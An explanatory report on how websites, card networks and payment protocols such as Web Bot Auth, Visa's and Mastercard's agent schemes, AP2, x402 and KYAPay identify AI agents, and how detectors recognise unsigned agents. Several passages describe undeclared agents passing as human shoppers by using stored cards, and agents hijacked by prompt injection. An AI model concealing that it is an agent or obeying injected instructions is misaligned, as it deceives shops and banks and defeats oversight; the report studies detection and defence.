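Some developers object that these lists let a handful of companies control which agents can use the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* makes this objection in detail. It criticises Cloudflare's programme but calls signatures the right long-term tool. An operator that wants wide recognition has to apply to one company, Cloudflare, meet its policy and send enough traffic to stay listed. Cloudflare then checks the signatures, supplies the rules that websites apply to them and sells the statistics. New and specialised agents start at a disadvantage. Agent Community sees a business motive, because corporate customers will pay for a vetted label.

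Cloudflare's defaults strengthen the objection, because a list of approved bots matters more when unlisted ones are kept out. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes the company's July 2025 decision to block AI crawlers by default as the first time a major infrastructure provider had made access opt-in for non-human visitors. Lee and Becker themselves call the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth". An honest operator that Cloudflare rejected by mistake would suffer the same harm.

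Cloudflare also has a stake in the market it supervises. It rents out Browser Rendering, which competes with Browserbase, and it runs a marketplace where crawlers pay for content. Its rivals therefore have to accept a competitor's judgement of whether their agents behave well. This isn't evidence that Cloudflare has favoured its own products. It gives Browser Rendering's traffic a bot score of 1, which marks it as automated, and it classed Browser Rendering as a signed agent on the same day as its rivals.

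The complaint about traffic may be out of date. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, because the company had to be able to find the bot in its sampled data. The current policy states no minimum. A small operator that finds signatures too much trouble can also qualify with reverse DNS or a list of IP addresses, although both methods suit operators that have their own machines.

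Defenders of the protocol can answer that it needs no gatekeeper. The draft does not require operators to register with anyone, and each website can decide what a signer may do.

The Web Bot Auth draft does not require operators to register their keys, but Cloudflare counts an operator's signatures only after the operator has registered its key directory. On Cloudflare's test page, even a valid signature fails if the key is unregistered. The practice is common enough to have influenced how others describe the standard. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), an academic paper on verifying agents, explains Web Bot Auth as a check "against registered public keys", which describes Cloudflare's use of it rather than the draft.

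The owner of a website behind Cloudflare can still write rules for particular bots, or ask Cloudflare's support staff to switch off signature checks and run their own. Cloudflare publishes free software for running these checks. A large retailer with a security team might do this, but the owner of a small shop is more likely to keep the default settings, and probably chose Cloudflare to avoid such work. Rijo notes that in most deployments a proxy in front of the website checks the signature, so the company that runs the proxy usually decides which signers a site can easily recognise.

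Other verifiers come closer to the open design. Chokshi says Akamai's use of operators' own key directories avoids the need for fixed lists of approved bots, and Edge Network reports whichever domain signed. But a website that receives a valid signature from an unknown domain still needs a reason to let the visitor in, and a small operator has no reputation to offer. An open protocol lets the operator build one, since websites can recognise it on each visit, but doesn't ensure that they will admit it the first time.

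A small operator can rely on a larger company's standing by running its agent on AgentCore or on one of Browserbase's signed browsers. The operator then doesn't have to apply to every verifier separately, but it depends on the platform. Browserbase offers its signed browsers through its sales team. AgentCore currently signs for all its customers with the same service key, though Amazon plans to introduce separate ones. Until then, the signature identifies Amazon's service, and a website that uses it to block one misbehaving customer blocks all of them. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) discusses a related problem, that such intermediaries hide their users.

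Lee and Becker partly concede the objection. They write that trust passed through known intermediaries may not extend beyond users "who can afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy. They suggest looking into private rate limiting, which would let a website cap a visitor's requests without learning who the visitor is.

The gatekeepers would matter more if services started requiring signatures. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends checking the operator's signature on every consequential request from an agent, with the rule "No signature, no entry". A service that did this with an open verifier would admit any operator able to publish a key, subject to the other checks Loosemore recommends. If it relied on a vendor's list instead, the vendor would also decide which agents could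 apply for a permit or appeal a fine.

The objection is right about recognition, at least across Cloudflare's part of the web, but overstated as a claim about the whole system, because websites can overrule the defaults and other verifiers work differently. The objection also complicates the plan to single out undeclared agents, because a website that relies on Cloudflare's Verified status puts honest agents that sign with unregistered keys in the same group as agents that do not sign at all. The group that needs checking would then stay larger than the signing rate suggests, unless the website also looked at signatures from operators that Cloudflare has not approved.

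## How do card networks mark a purchase made by an agent?

Card networks keep their own lists of approved agents, which cover paying as well as browsing. On 14 October 2025, Visa (2025) launched the Trusted Agent Protocol, a way for shops to tell approved agents from malicious bots. The same day, Mastercard published a framework for shops that want to accept purchases through Agent Pay, a programme it had announced in April.

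Both networks mark an agent's purchase in the web request and in the payment. The agent signs its web requests so that the shop can recognise it, and pays with an agent token so that the network and the issuing bank can recognise it. Because the signature and the token work independently, a shop may know that its customer is an agent when the bank doesn't, or the other way round.

### Joining Visa's scheme

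A company whose agent will pay with Visa cards must join Visa Intelligent Commerce, the wider programme around the protocol. It must also complete certification and enter its agent in a registry. The company tests its software on dummy data in two stages and needs Visa's approval before each move towards live payments. At the launch, Visa would not tell VentureBeat how many agents it had approved or how long vetting took, and it gave no details of its criteria or fees.

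Visa registers the company behind an agent as a token requestor, a business allowed to request substitute card numbers, called tokens. It sets the company's type to "AI_AGENT", so Visa knows that any token the company requests is for an agent. A small developer can work through an intermediary that holds the registration. The intermediary has to identify the developer in every call, so Visa can tell the intermediary's clients apart. Websites that receive Amazon AgentCore's shared signature can't tell AgentCore's clients apart.

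Next, the user adds a card. The agent's app collects the card number and security code, sends them to Visa and gets back a reference to a new token. The issuing bank may ask the user to confirm the request, for example with a code sent by text message, so it may learn about the agent before the user buys anything. The user then sets up a passkey, a key pair tied to their device that they typically unlock with a fingerprint or a PIN. The agent can't buy anything without a passkey unless Visa has approved an exception.

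Under Visa's scheme, the agent's app handles the raw card details once, when the user adds the card. Mastercard tells shops in *Level 1 Agentic Commerce* that agents never handle these details, which may be true at the checkout.

### A pair of shoes with Visa

The *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) from Cybersource, Visa's payment-processing company, includes a sample instruction from a customer who wants black running shoes in size 10.5 and will pay up to $150. Suppose a registered agent receives this instruction and finds a suitable pair for $120.

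1. The agent's service sends the instruction to Visa, and the user approves it with the passkey. Visa now knows that an agent is shopping, and within what limit.
2. The agent opens the shop's product pages. It signs each request and adds the tag "agent-browser-auth", which means that it is browsing. If the shop checks signatures, it learns here that the visitor is a Visa-approved agent.
3. The agent can also tell the shop who the customer is, if the user has agreed to this.
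4. The agent asks Visa for a payment credential for this purchase. Visa checks the agent's signature before releasing one.
5. The agent goes to the checkout, where its signed requests carry the tag "agent-payer-auth", and submits the credential. The shop learns that the agent intends to pay.
6. The payment request for $120 travels to Visa, which recognises the token as an agent's, translates it into the real card number and contacts the issuing bank. The bank can presumably see the agent label too, and approves or declines the payment.
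7. The agent reports the outcome to Visa, which can use the report if the user later disputes the payment.

Besides the price, the user can set limits such as the types of shop where the agent may spend and whether it must ask before paying, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. The limits load into Visa's own network, so they do not rely on the agent alone to follow them. Visa also binds each token to one agent, so a different agent should not be able to use it.

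According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the customer data in step 3 can include an email address, phone number or loyalty number. It can also include a Payment Account Reference, a number that identifies a card account but cannot be used to pay. A shop that has the customer's card on file could use this reference to find that card. If the shop then charged the stored card instead of the agent's token, the shop would know that an agent was involved, but the bank probably would not.

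The agent signs the customer data and the payment data separately from the web request. Didit's *Agentic commerce needs an identity layer* describes three linked signatures, covering the agent, the consumer or device, and the payment. Without the links, an attacker could attach one customer's payment data to another customer's request. The tests for shops in Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* include checking the signature on the payment data and the nonce that binds that data to the rest of the request.

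### What the shop checks

With plain Web Bot Auth, anyone who controls a domain can publish a key and start signing. In the card schemes, the network vets each agent, then publishes its key in the network's own directory. A valid signature therefore shows that Visa or Mastercard approved the agent, which is useful to a shop that has never heard of the company behind it. However, controlling approval gives the networks the same kind of gatekeeping power that critics of Cloudflare's list object to.

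Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how Cloudflare checks these signatures for shops. Cloudflare mostly follows the same procedure as for any Web Bot Auth request, but gets the key from the card network's directory. Before verifying the signature, it also checks that the nonce has not appeared recently, and then that the tag is either the one for browsing or the one for paying.

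The nonce check is stricter than usual, since Cloudflare does not check nonces on ordinary Web Bot Auth requests. Cloudflare also planned a ready-made rule that would let agents registered with Visa or Mastercard past a shop's other bot defences, which would directly reward operators for registering.

Mastercard recommends similar checks but starts with the tag. If the tag is missing, the shop applies its normal policy for bots, but if the tag is present and any later check fails, the shop blocks the request. This could block honest agents. For example, if the directory is offline and the shop can't retrieve a registered agent's key, Mastercard's procedure blocks the agent, although it might have got in with no signature. The Web Bot Auth draft recommends treating such a request as unverified and falling back on older checks.

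Some of the published examples don't follow the rules. Mastercard tells shops to reject signatures that last longer than eight minutes, but the signature in its sample request lasts an hour. Its sample code accepts only Visa's two tags, so a shop that copied it would turn away agents with Mastercard's tag. The code also checks the nonce and records it in separate steps, so a replayed request could get through between them. Lohe and Allen's sample browsing request has the general tag "web-bot-auth", which would fail Cloudflare's tag check. These mistakes are easy to fix, but they could cause some early versions to reject genuine agents.

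### The same shoes with Mastercard

Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before it can make payments, and gives it a unique identity, according to *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025). The agent then pays with what Mastercard calls agentic tokens. Depending on what the user authorised, a token may be limited to one use, one shop or a set period.

To buy the $120 shoes, the agent signs its requests with the tag "Agent-pay-auth". Mastercard's guide for shops gives this tag for both browsing and paying, so the shop can't tell from the tag alone which the agent is doing. At checkout, the agent enters its token in the ordinary card fields. Mastercard designed the token to fit these fields so that shops would not have to change their forms. The form treats the token as a normal card number, and the shop's payment processor passes it on.

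This makes the scheme easy to adopt, but a shop that doesn't check signatures may not know that it has sold shoes to an agent. Mastercard and the issuing bank can still recognise the purchase by its token. According to Eco, a company that sells payment technology, Mastercard's fraud scoring also takes into account which agent is paying and how recently the user gave consent.

Shops that do more technical work can receive more information. Fourez lists the basket's contents, the spending limit, the period in which the agent may buy, and whether the user was involved or left the agent to act alone. With this data, the shop could see that the user had authorised up to $150, so the $120 order was within the limit.

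Mastercard forbids agents in these programmes to pay with a card that the shop already has on file, even if the agent has logged in to the user's account. It says this is because the bank could not recognise such a payment as an agent's. Mastercard relies on the agents to comply and tells shops they need not do anything.

American Express has a similar programme, Agentic Commerce Experiences, for agents that register with it. These agents also pay with tokens, and American Express planned to build the programme on Web Bot Auth, according to Digital Transactions' *Visa Launches Trusted Agent, an Agentic Commerce Protocol*. American Express issues many of its own cards, so it is often both the network that recognises the agent and the bank that approves the payment.

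### The same shoes with a stored card

Now suppose the user runs OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on their own laptop. The user has an account at the shop, with a card on file. The agent opens the user's browser, logs in, puts the $120 shoes in the basket and clicks the button to buy them.

The shop charges the stored card just as if the user had clicked. The issuing bank sees a normal online card payment, with the shop's name and the amount. Neither the bank nor the card network can tell from the payment that an agent was involved. The same is true if the agent types the card number into the form.

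Many shops store a token in place of the card number to reduce the damage from theft. The network issues that token to the shop rather than to an agent, so it doesn't mark the purchase as an agent's.

Extra authentication does little to help the bank detect an agent. The bank might use 3-D Secure, which asks the cardholder to confirm an online payment, often in the bank's app. When the user approves the $120 payment, the bank has good evidence that the cardholder wanted it, but still doesn't know that software chose the shoes and filled in the form.

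Some agents fall between these cases because they have only one of the two marks:

| Signature | Agent token | Does the shop know? | Does the bank know? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes, if it checks | Yes | A registered agent that follows the network's rules |
| Yes | No | Yes, if it checks | No | An agent that signs with its own key and types in a card number |
| No | Yes | Not from the purchase itself | Yes | A registered agent whose signing software has failed |
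| No | No | No | No | OpenClaw with a stored card |

A bank and a shop would therefore count different purchases as undeclared. If every agent signed its web requests but half the agents paid with stored cards, shops could recognise all the agents but banks could recognise only half. A high signing rate on the web would not by itself make undeclared purchases stand out at the bank.

Mastercard does not treat agents as suspicious merely because they are unregistered. Its *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* describes the users of OpenClaw and similar agents as real customers and advises shops not to block them. It recommends letting all agents browse and adding checks at checkout, such as an account login, a purchase limit or 3-D Secure, for agents without credentials. An undeclared agent in the user's own browser could avoid any special treatment, because the shop may not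 realise it is an agent. It could also pass most of the recommended checks with the user's help.

### How far the schemes have spread

Agents were making real purchases through these schemes by 2026, but probably not many. Mastercard reports live transactions in several markets, including Thailand and Latin America. In March 2026, Mastercard and the bank Santander announced what they called Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent. KYE Protocol's *Agent purchasing* notes that both companies called this a pilot, not a commercial rollout.

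PaymentsJournal's *Mastercard upgrades agentic commerce platform ahead of the holidays* reported that Mastercard planned to start its US rollout with Citi and U.S. Bank cardholders and extend it to all its US cardholders by the holiday season. That would make a very large number of cards eligible, but we can infer little from it about how many people use their cards for purchases made by agents.

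There are also few public figures on Visa's scheme. A post on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, mentions "hundreds" of completed transactions and more than 20 agent platforms connecting to the scheme. In April 2026 Visa launched Intelligent Commerce Connect, which gives businesses a single connection for agent payments with Visa and other cards. The Paypers' *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments* described it as a pilot with a small group of partners, with wider availability to follow during 2026.

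Visa has forecast millions of agent purchases by the 2026 holiday season, according to Mastercard's guide. Visa handled 289 billion transactions in the year to September 2024, according to VentureBeat, so even ten million agent purchases would be only about one in 29,000. Neither Visa nor Mastercard appears to publish a running count of payments made with agent tokens, and nobody has a reliable count of purchases by undeclared agents.

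More shops may join as connecting gets simpler. Mastercard's Agent Connect links a shop to several agents and payment providers at once. Digital Transactions names Samsung and the travel company Trip.com among the businesses that will adopt it. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, the company behind Alipay+, have also started work on a shared framework for identifying agents. An agent currently has to meet each network's requirements separately, so common rules could make registration cheaper for operators.

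### Who bears the loss in a dispute?

A cardholder who doesn't recognise an online payment can ask their bank for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. If the payment was fraudulent, the shop usually bears the loss. But if the cardholder was properly authenticated, for instance through 3-D Secure, the loss generally moves to the issuing bank. The card industry calls this a liability shift.

The agent schemes have mostly kept these rules. Mastercard tells shops that the standard chargeback rights and dispute procedures apply to agents' purchases. When Visa launched its protocol, VentureBeat noted that the company had not published detailed guidance on disputes over such purchases. Payments that use Cybersource's passkey service are eligible for a liability shift, which could benefit shops. If the user approved the $120 purchase with a passkey and later called it fraud, the bank might bear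 the loss, whereas the shop probably would if the purchase had used a stored card with no authentication.

This gives shops a fairly weak reason to prefer registered agents, because the shop's protection comes from authenticating the cardholder, not from knowing that the customer is an agent. A shop could get similar protection by using 3-D Secure for every purchase, including those by undeclared agents.

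Fraud rules also deal poorly with an agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent buys blue shoes when the user asked for black. The user authorised the agent to shop, so this isn't fraud in the usual sense, and the shop delivered what the agent ordered. American Express offers cardholders Agent Purchase Protection, which covers losses from an agent's error if the agent is registered. Of the benefits the three networks describe, this is the clearest financial reason for a user to choose a registered agent, but it doesn't give an operator that wants to stay concealed a similar reason to register.

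Registered agents may also leave better evidence. In March 2026 Mastercard published Verifiable Intent, a format it developed with Google for a tamper-resistant record of the user's identity, what they told the agent to do and what the agent bought. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reports that Mastercard intends the record to make disputes faster to resolve. If a user disputed an order for blue shoes, the record would show whether they had asked for blue or the agent had made a mistake. For the purchase with a stored card, the bank would have no such record and might never learn that an agent had placed the order.

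## What do agent payment protocols record about who is paying?

Card networks identify an agent by registering its operator and issuing the agent a special token. Other companies have published payment protocols that work without a card network's registry. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what the user allowed the agent to buy. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets an agent pay without giving the shop a card number. x402 handles small payments in digital dollars, and KYAPay attaches an identity to a payment.

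### AP2 and its mandates

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. The protocol is built around mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. The first version had three kinds. A Cart Mandate showed that the user had approved a finished basket. An Intent Mandate covered purchases made while the user was absent, such as buying shoes once the price fell below $100. It included the agent's summary of the request, so the user could catch a misunderstanding before signing. A Payment Mandate held information for the card network and the issuing bank.

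AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, reduces the mandates to two. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and a Payment Mandate covers the money. Either can be open, setting limits for an order that doesn't exist yet, or closed, applying to one particular order.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for a pair of gold sneakers that the agent may buy for up to $200 while the user is away. The purchase would go like this:

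1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate, which names the sneakers and the shop, and an open Payment Mandate, which sets the $200 limit. It puts its own public key in both, so that no other agent can use them.
2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen controlled by ordinary software and not by an AI model, shows the terms to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface has both mandates signed. In the sample they last an hour.
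3. The agent finds the sneakers for $199. The shop signs a description of the order.
4. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Both contain a hash of the shop's signed order.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet. The provider checks that $199 is within the limit and releases a payment token.
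6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the shop, which checks that the goods match. The shop's payment processor checks the Payment Mandates and takes the money.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

Open mandates are unnecessary when the user is present, because the user sees and approves the final order on the trusted surface.

The shop reads the Checkout Mandate, while the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network read the Payment Mandate. A shop that uses an outside processor therefore doesn't have to learn that the user would have paid $200. The agent can also hide parts of a mandate behind hashes and reveal only what the recipient needs. If the user would accept red or blue shoes and the agent buys blue, the agent can hide the red option from the shop.

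In a dispute, the card network can use the hash of the order to match the two mandates. If the user approved a basket with the wrong shoes in it, the mandate shows that they accepted the mistake. If the user was away, the network can compare the order with the limits they set.

### Whose signature shows consent?

AP2 allows two ways of signing a mandate, and the signatures prove different things. In one, a bank or another issuer gives the user a digital credential in advance, and the user's approval triggers a signature with that credential. In the other, the agent's operator shows the user the terms and signs with its own key, as in the sneaker example. A valid signature from the operator proves that the operator vouches for the user's consent, but a dishonest operator could sign without asking the user.

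A signature from the user's credential is better evidence of consent than one from the agent's operator, but weaker evidence of who runs the agent. When the operator signs, the shop has to know and trust the operator. A user's credential can authorise many different agents, and the shop doesn't need a relationship with any of them. An open mandate still contains the agent's public key, but AP2 has no directory that connects the key to a company.

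This is because AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions that hijack it. They therefore treat every AI agent as a possible attacker and limit what it can buy, whoever operates it. An undeclared agent could still present a valid mandate. A shop may choose to deal only with agents it trusts, but AP2 leaves that to the commerce protocol, the separate layer that handles catalogues and baskets.

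### What the bank learns from AP2

The first version of AP2 required every Payment Mandate to show that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. But it said only that the mandate "may be shared" with the issuing bank, so sending the bank this information was optional.

The current version is looser, because a closed Payment Mandate must identify the order, the payee, the amount and the payment method, but has no required field for an agent's involvement. According to the documentation, the payment message to the bank "may" indicate that an agent was involved. The credential provider and the processor can tell that an agent is paying from the fact that they receive a mandate, but the bank knows only if one of them passes this on.

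Some purchases by agents will leave no AP2 record. If a shop doesn't support mandates, it can return an error, and the agent may use a normal checkout instead. According to the specification, a normal checkout can also often replace the mandates when the user is present.

### Standards work in 2026

AP2 may still change, because Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The alliance announced the donation on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, the record of a user's instructions that it developed with Google. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a second group on how agents authenticate.

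Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the two contributions, AP2 and Verifiable Intent, as complementary. AP2 sets out how an agent, a shop and a wallet exchange the user's authorisation, and Verifiable Intent turns that authorisation into evidence that a bank or network can check for itself. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* calls both a foundation for the group to evaluate and develop, so the final standard could differ from either.

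Neither contribution establishes who the agent is. Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the question of who or what is on the other end of an agent's purchase is still unresolved. He wants every agent to have lasting cryptographic proof of what it is and who deployed it. AP2 v0.2 doesn't require this, so FIDO would have to add it or rely on another standard, such as Web Bot Auth.

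EMVCo, the technical body that manages the chip card specifications, has released a draft framework for agents' card payments and asked for feedback. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the framework would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer authorised, which they don't routinely share today. If banks adopted it, they could learn more about declared agents, but a purchase with a stored card would presumably still arrive without this information.

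### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and the payment processor Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, together with a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT. Under this protocol, ChatGPT sends the basket to an interface the shop has built for agents instead of filling in the shop's checkout form. The shop replies with the price and delivery options, and the user confirms the order in the chat.

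To pay, OpenAI sends the user's card details to a payment processor and receives a token in return. The token has an expiry time and a maximum amount, such as $120 for a $120 pair of shoes, and only one shop can charge it. The shop charges it through the processor and never sees the card number.

This token comes from the processor, unlike Visa's and Mastercard's agent tokens, so the issuing bank doesn't learn about the agent from the token alone. The bank would probably see an ordinary online payment unless the processor added a label or used a card network's agent token to process the payment.

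The shop, by contrast, knows which service is sending the requests, because it has agreed with OpenAI in advance on how to authenticate them. Such agreements are manageable for shops that build a dedicated connection, but would be impractical for every website an agent might visit.

The shop has less direct evidence of the user's consent. The token shows how much the shop may charge, but the user hasn't signed anything that the shop can check. If the user later denied confirming the order, the shop would depend on OpenAI's records of the conversation.

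### x402

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced x402 in 2025, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. x402 payments use stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The name comes from the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which had gone largely unused for decades.

Say an agent wants a page of shoe test results that costs two cents.

1. The agent requests the page.
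2. The website answers with the code 402, the price, the stablecoins it accepts and the address of its wallet.
3. The agent's software signs a transfer. In the usual method, the signed text contains the agent's wallet address, the website's wallet address, the amount, a time limit and a random number that prevents reuse.
4. The agent repeats its request and attaches the signed transfer.
5. The website checks the signature and the wallet's balance, or has another company check them. One of them submits the transfer to a blockchain, the shared public ledger that records who holds the coins.
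6. The website sends the page.

An x402 payment signature proves that the payer controls the wallet, but it doesn't identify the payer. Unlike Web Bot Auth, x402 has no directory that links a key to an operator. Software calculates the wallet address from the key, and anyone can create a new wallet on a laptop in seconds.

The signed text contains no reference to an AI agent, a user or an instruction to buy, so a person with wallet software could sign an identical transfer. If a user told the agent to spend at most a dollar, the website would have no record of that limit.

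The payer isn't completely anonymous, because anyone can read the ledger. A website can recognise a returning wallet, and an investigator could trace the coins back to an exchange that checked its customer's identity. But a website selling pages for two cents is unlikely to trace them, and an operator can keep changing wallets to avoid recognition.

An agent can combine x402 with AP2, and AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase that does this. The credential provider would then have a mandate to check as well as a transfer. But x402 does not require a mandate, so a website that accepts plain x402 payments gets only the transfer.

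### Cloudflare's wallets

Cloudflare is building x402 into its network, which could make these payments much more common. On 1 July 2026, it opened a waiting list for a service that lets websites behind Cloudflare charge for any page, dataset or software interface (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). Websites could already charge crawlers, but the newer system lets them charge any caller (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*).

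In August, Cloudflare announced plans for two kinds of buyer wallet, Account Wallets for people and Virtual Wallets for agents. The owner of an Account Wallet adds money and lets an agent spend some of it from a Virtual Wallet. The money comes from a bank transfer and is then converted into stablecoins, according to Fortune (2026).

Agents with these wallets can also have a name. An organisation could give its research agent the address research.example.cloudflare.pay, so that websites can see whose agent it is. Cloudflare argues that this would help websites offer free trials, which are hard to offer to agents when one person can start dozens of agents. A website could allow one trial per organisation.

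But Cloudflare calls the name "completely optional", so a website can receive a valid payment from one of these wallets without learning who sent it. Cloudflare links the wallet to an account, so it may recognise agents that haven't declared themselves to anyone else.

The names are also only as reliable as the process for claiming them. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reported that claiming a name was the only part of the service that worked in August, and that people had already complained about squatting, where someone takes a name that another party would expect to own. The planned spending controls apply to each payment separately, so an agent could do something its owner never intended through many small, permitted purchases.

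### KYAPay

Skyfire, a company that handles payments for agents, designed KYAPay to connect a payment to an identity. "KYA" stands for "Know Your Agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks. Once an operator has registered its agent and passed verification, the agent receives a JSON Web Token, a short text that contains claims and the issuer's signature. The agent sends the token with each request, and the website or its security provider checks the signature and reads the claims.

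The claims can cover which agent is acting, on whose behalf, and what payment it may make. This is more than a Web Bot Auth signature shows. Akamai, a Skyfire partner, thinks the extra detail would help websites respond to abuse. If one user tricked a shopping agent into buying up stock during a sale under several accounts, the shop could block that user and keep serving the agent's other users.

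That benefit comes with a loss of privacy, because each website that reads the token may learn something about the user. Sending the same token repeatedly is also riskier than signing each request separately. If the token isn't tied to a key that the agent holds, someone who copies it could use it until it expires.

A shop that accepts the claims in a KYAPay token relies on the issuer, Skyfire, to have checked the operator, much as a shop that accepts Visa's directory relies on Visa's checks.

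### Comparing the protocols

The table covers what a seller can learn through each protocol alone. An agent could add a Web Bot Auth signature to its requests under any of them.

| Protocol | Is the agent named? | Is the operator named? | Is the user's consent recorded? | Can an agent pay without declaring itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | No, only its key appears, and only if the user is away | Only if the operator signs for the user | Yes, with the user's credential or the operator's word | Yes, if the seller accepts the user's credential alone |
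| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Yes, as a known service | Yes | Not in a form the user has signed | No |
| x402 | No | No | No | Yes |
| x402 with a Cloudflare wallet | If it uses its optional name | If the name identifies the account's owner | Not to the seller | Yes |
| KYAPay | Yes | Yes, as far as Skyfire has checked | The token can carry a payment authorisation | No, if the seller requires a token |

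AP2 or x402 could reveal that a payer is an undeclared agent. With AP2, the shop would receive a mandate showing that an agent was buying, even if nobody had named its operator. With x402, the website couldn't be certain, but it could reasonably guess that the payer was software, because few people would sign a blockchain transfer to read a two-cent page. AP2 is more useful for finding undeclared agents because it works with card payments at ordinary shops and records what the user allowed. Anonymous payment is normal under x402, so an unnamed wallet would not look suspicious.

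The Agentic Commerce Protocol and KYAPay identify agents better, but an undeclared agent would not use them. It could instead pay with the user's stored card at the shop's normal checkout. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) says that any one protocol is unlikely to win, so a shop couldn't treat an agent's failure to use a particular protocol as a sign that the agent is hiding what it is.

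Agents already commonly use people's credentials in other settings. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, while the rest let them use shared keys or credentials made for people. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) notes that online services therefore can't tell a coding agent's actions from those of the developer whose credentials it uses. Neither paper measures shopping, but a shop faces the same difficulty when an agent uses a stored card.

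A shop could close this route only by requiring a mandate or an identity token for every purchase. That would also turn away people who shop for themselves, since they have no agent to supply one.

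## How well can an unsigned agent be recognised?

If an agent signs nothing and pays at the normal checkout, a shop can recognise it only by the traces its software leaves and by how it behaves on the page. Two rates measure how well a detector does this: the detection rate, which is the share of agent visits it recognises, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of human visits it wrongly classifies as agent-like.

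A detector's rate of catching agents means little without its rate of mistaking people for agents, and vice versa. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained 9,401 small detectors, each using one to five measurements of a visitor's behaviour. One that used a single measurement caught every agent, but only because it classified every visitor as an agent.

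### What a website can measure

A website first receives the visitor's network address and can look up whether it belongs to a data centre or a home internet provider. The visitor's software then opens an encrypted connection by listing the encryption methods it supports. Different programs tend to send different lists, so a hash of the list can serve as a fingerprint of the software. The request headers may add clues, such as a browser name that doesn't fit the rest of the request.

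Once a page has loaded, a script on it can read details of the browser and device, such as screen size, fonts and time zone, which together form a browser fingerprint. The script can also record behaviour, such as key-press timing, scrolling and the path of the mouse. Behaviour takes longer to collect than the other evidence, but it gave the best results in laboratory tests.

### Accuracy in the laboratory

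For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum. They ran seven agents on it 1,000 times each: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet browser, Manus, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, in 546 sessions altogether. Every visitor received a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who had made each visit.

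The researchers extracted 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features from the sessions. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. The classifier labelled each session as human or as one of the seven agents.

The classifier's F1 score was 0.82 with browser features alone, 0.999 with behaviour alone and 1, a perfect score, with both. F1 equals 2PR/(P + R), where P, the precision, is the share of sessions with a given label that belong in that category, and R, the recall, is the share of sessions in a category that get the right label.

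Browser features did worse because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude could have identical browser fingerprints when they ran on the same machine. They still behaved differently from each other and from people. The students averaged 120 milliseconds between key presses, with wide variation. Agents that typed averaged less than 10 milliseconds, and others pasted the text or filled in the field in one step. The students moved the mouse continuously, whereas the agents' pointers jumped straight to the target.

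Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, ran a similar test with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent and each of three conventional crawlers visited a seven-page site 30 times, and 30 people visited it once each. The classifier correctly identified every agent and every person from behaviour alone. Its accuracy was 86% using request timing, 82% using the headers and 77% using the encrypted connection.

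However, all 30 people used a laptop that belonged to the researchers. This protected their privacy but meant the classifier could have learned to recognise the laptop instead of the people. When the researchers removed features that might identify the machine or its network, the F1 score for humans fell from 0.97 to 0.84 with connection data but stayed perfect with behavioural data.

The behavioural result may partly reflect the design of the test. Four of the six agents skipped the same task in all 30 runs, and the behavioural features included which pages each visitor reached. The classifier could have used that pattern, which would not exist on another website.

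### Short visits and unfamiliar agents

These scores come from complete sessions, but a shop that wants to act before a payment has less evidence. After three requests, Kang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 score only a little above 0.6. In FP-Agent, accuracy levelled off after about a minute with both kinds of feature and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. The agents typically finished their tasks within three minutes, so a detector that relied on behaviour alone might reach its best accuracy too late.

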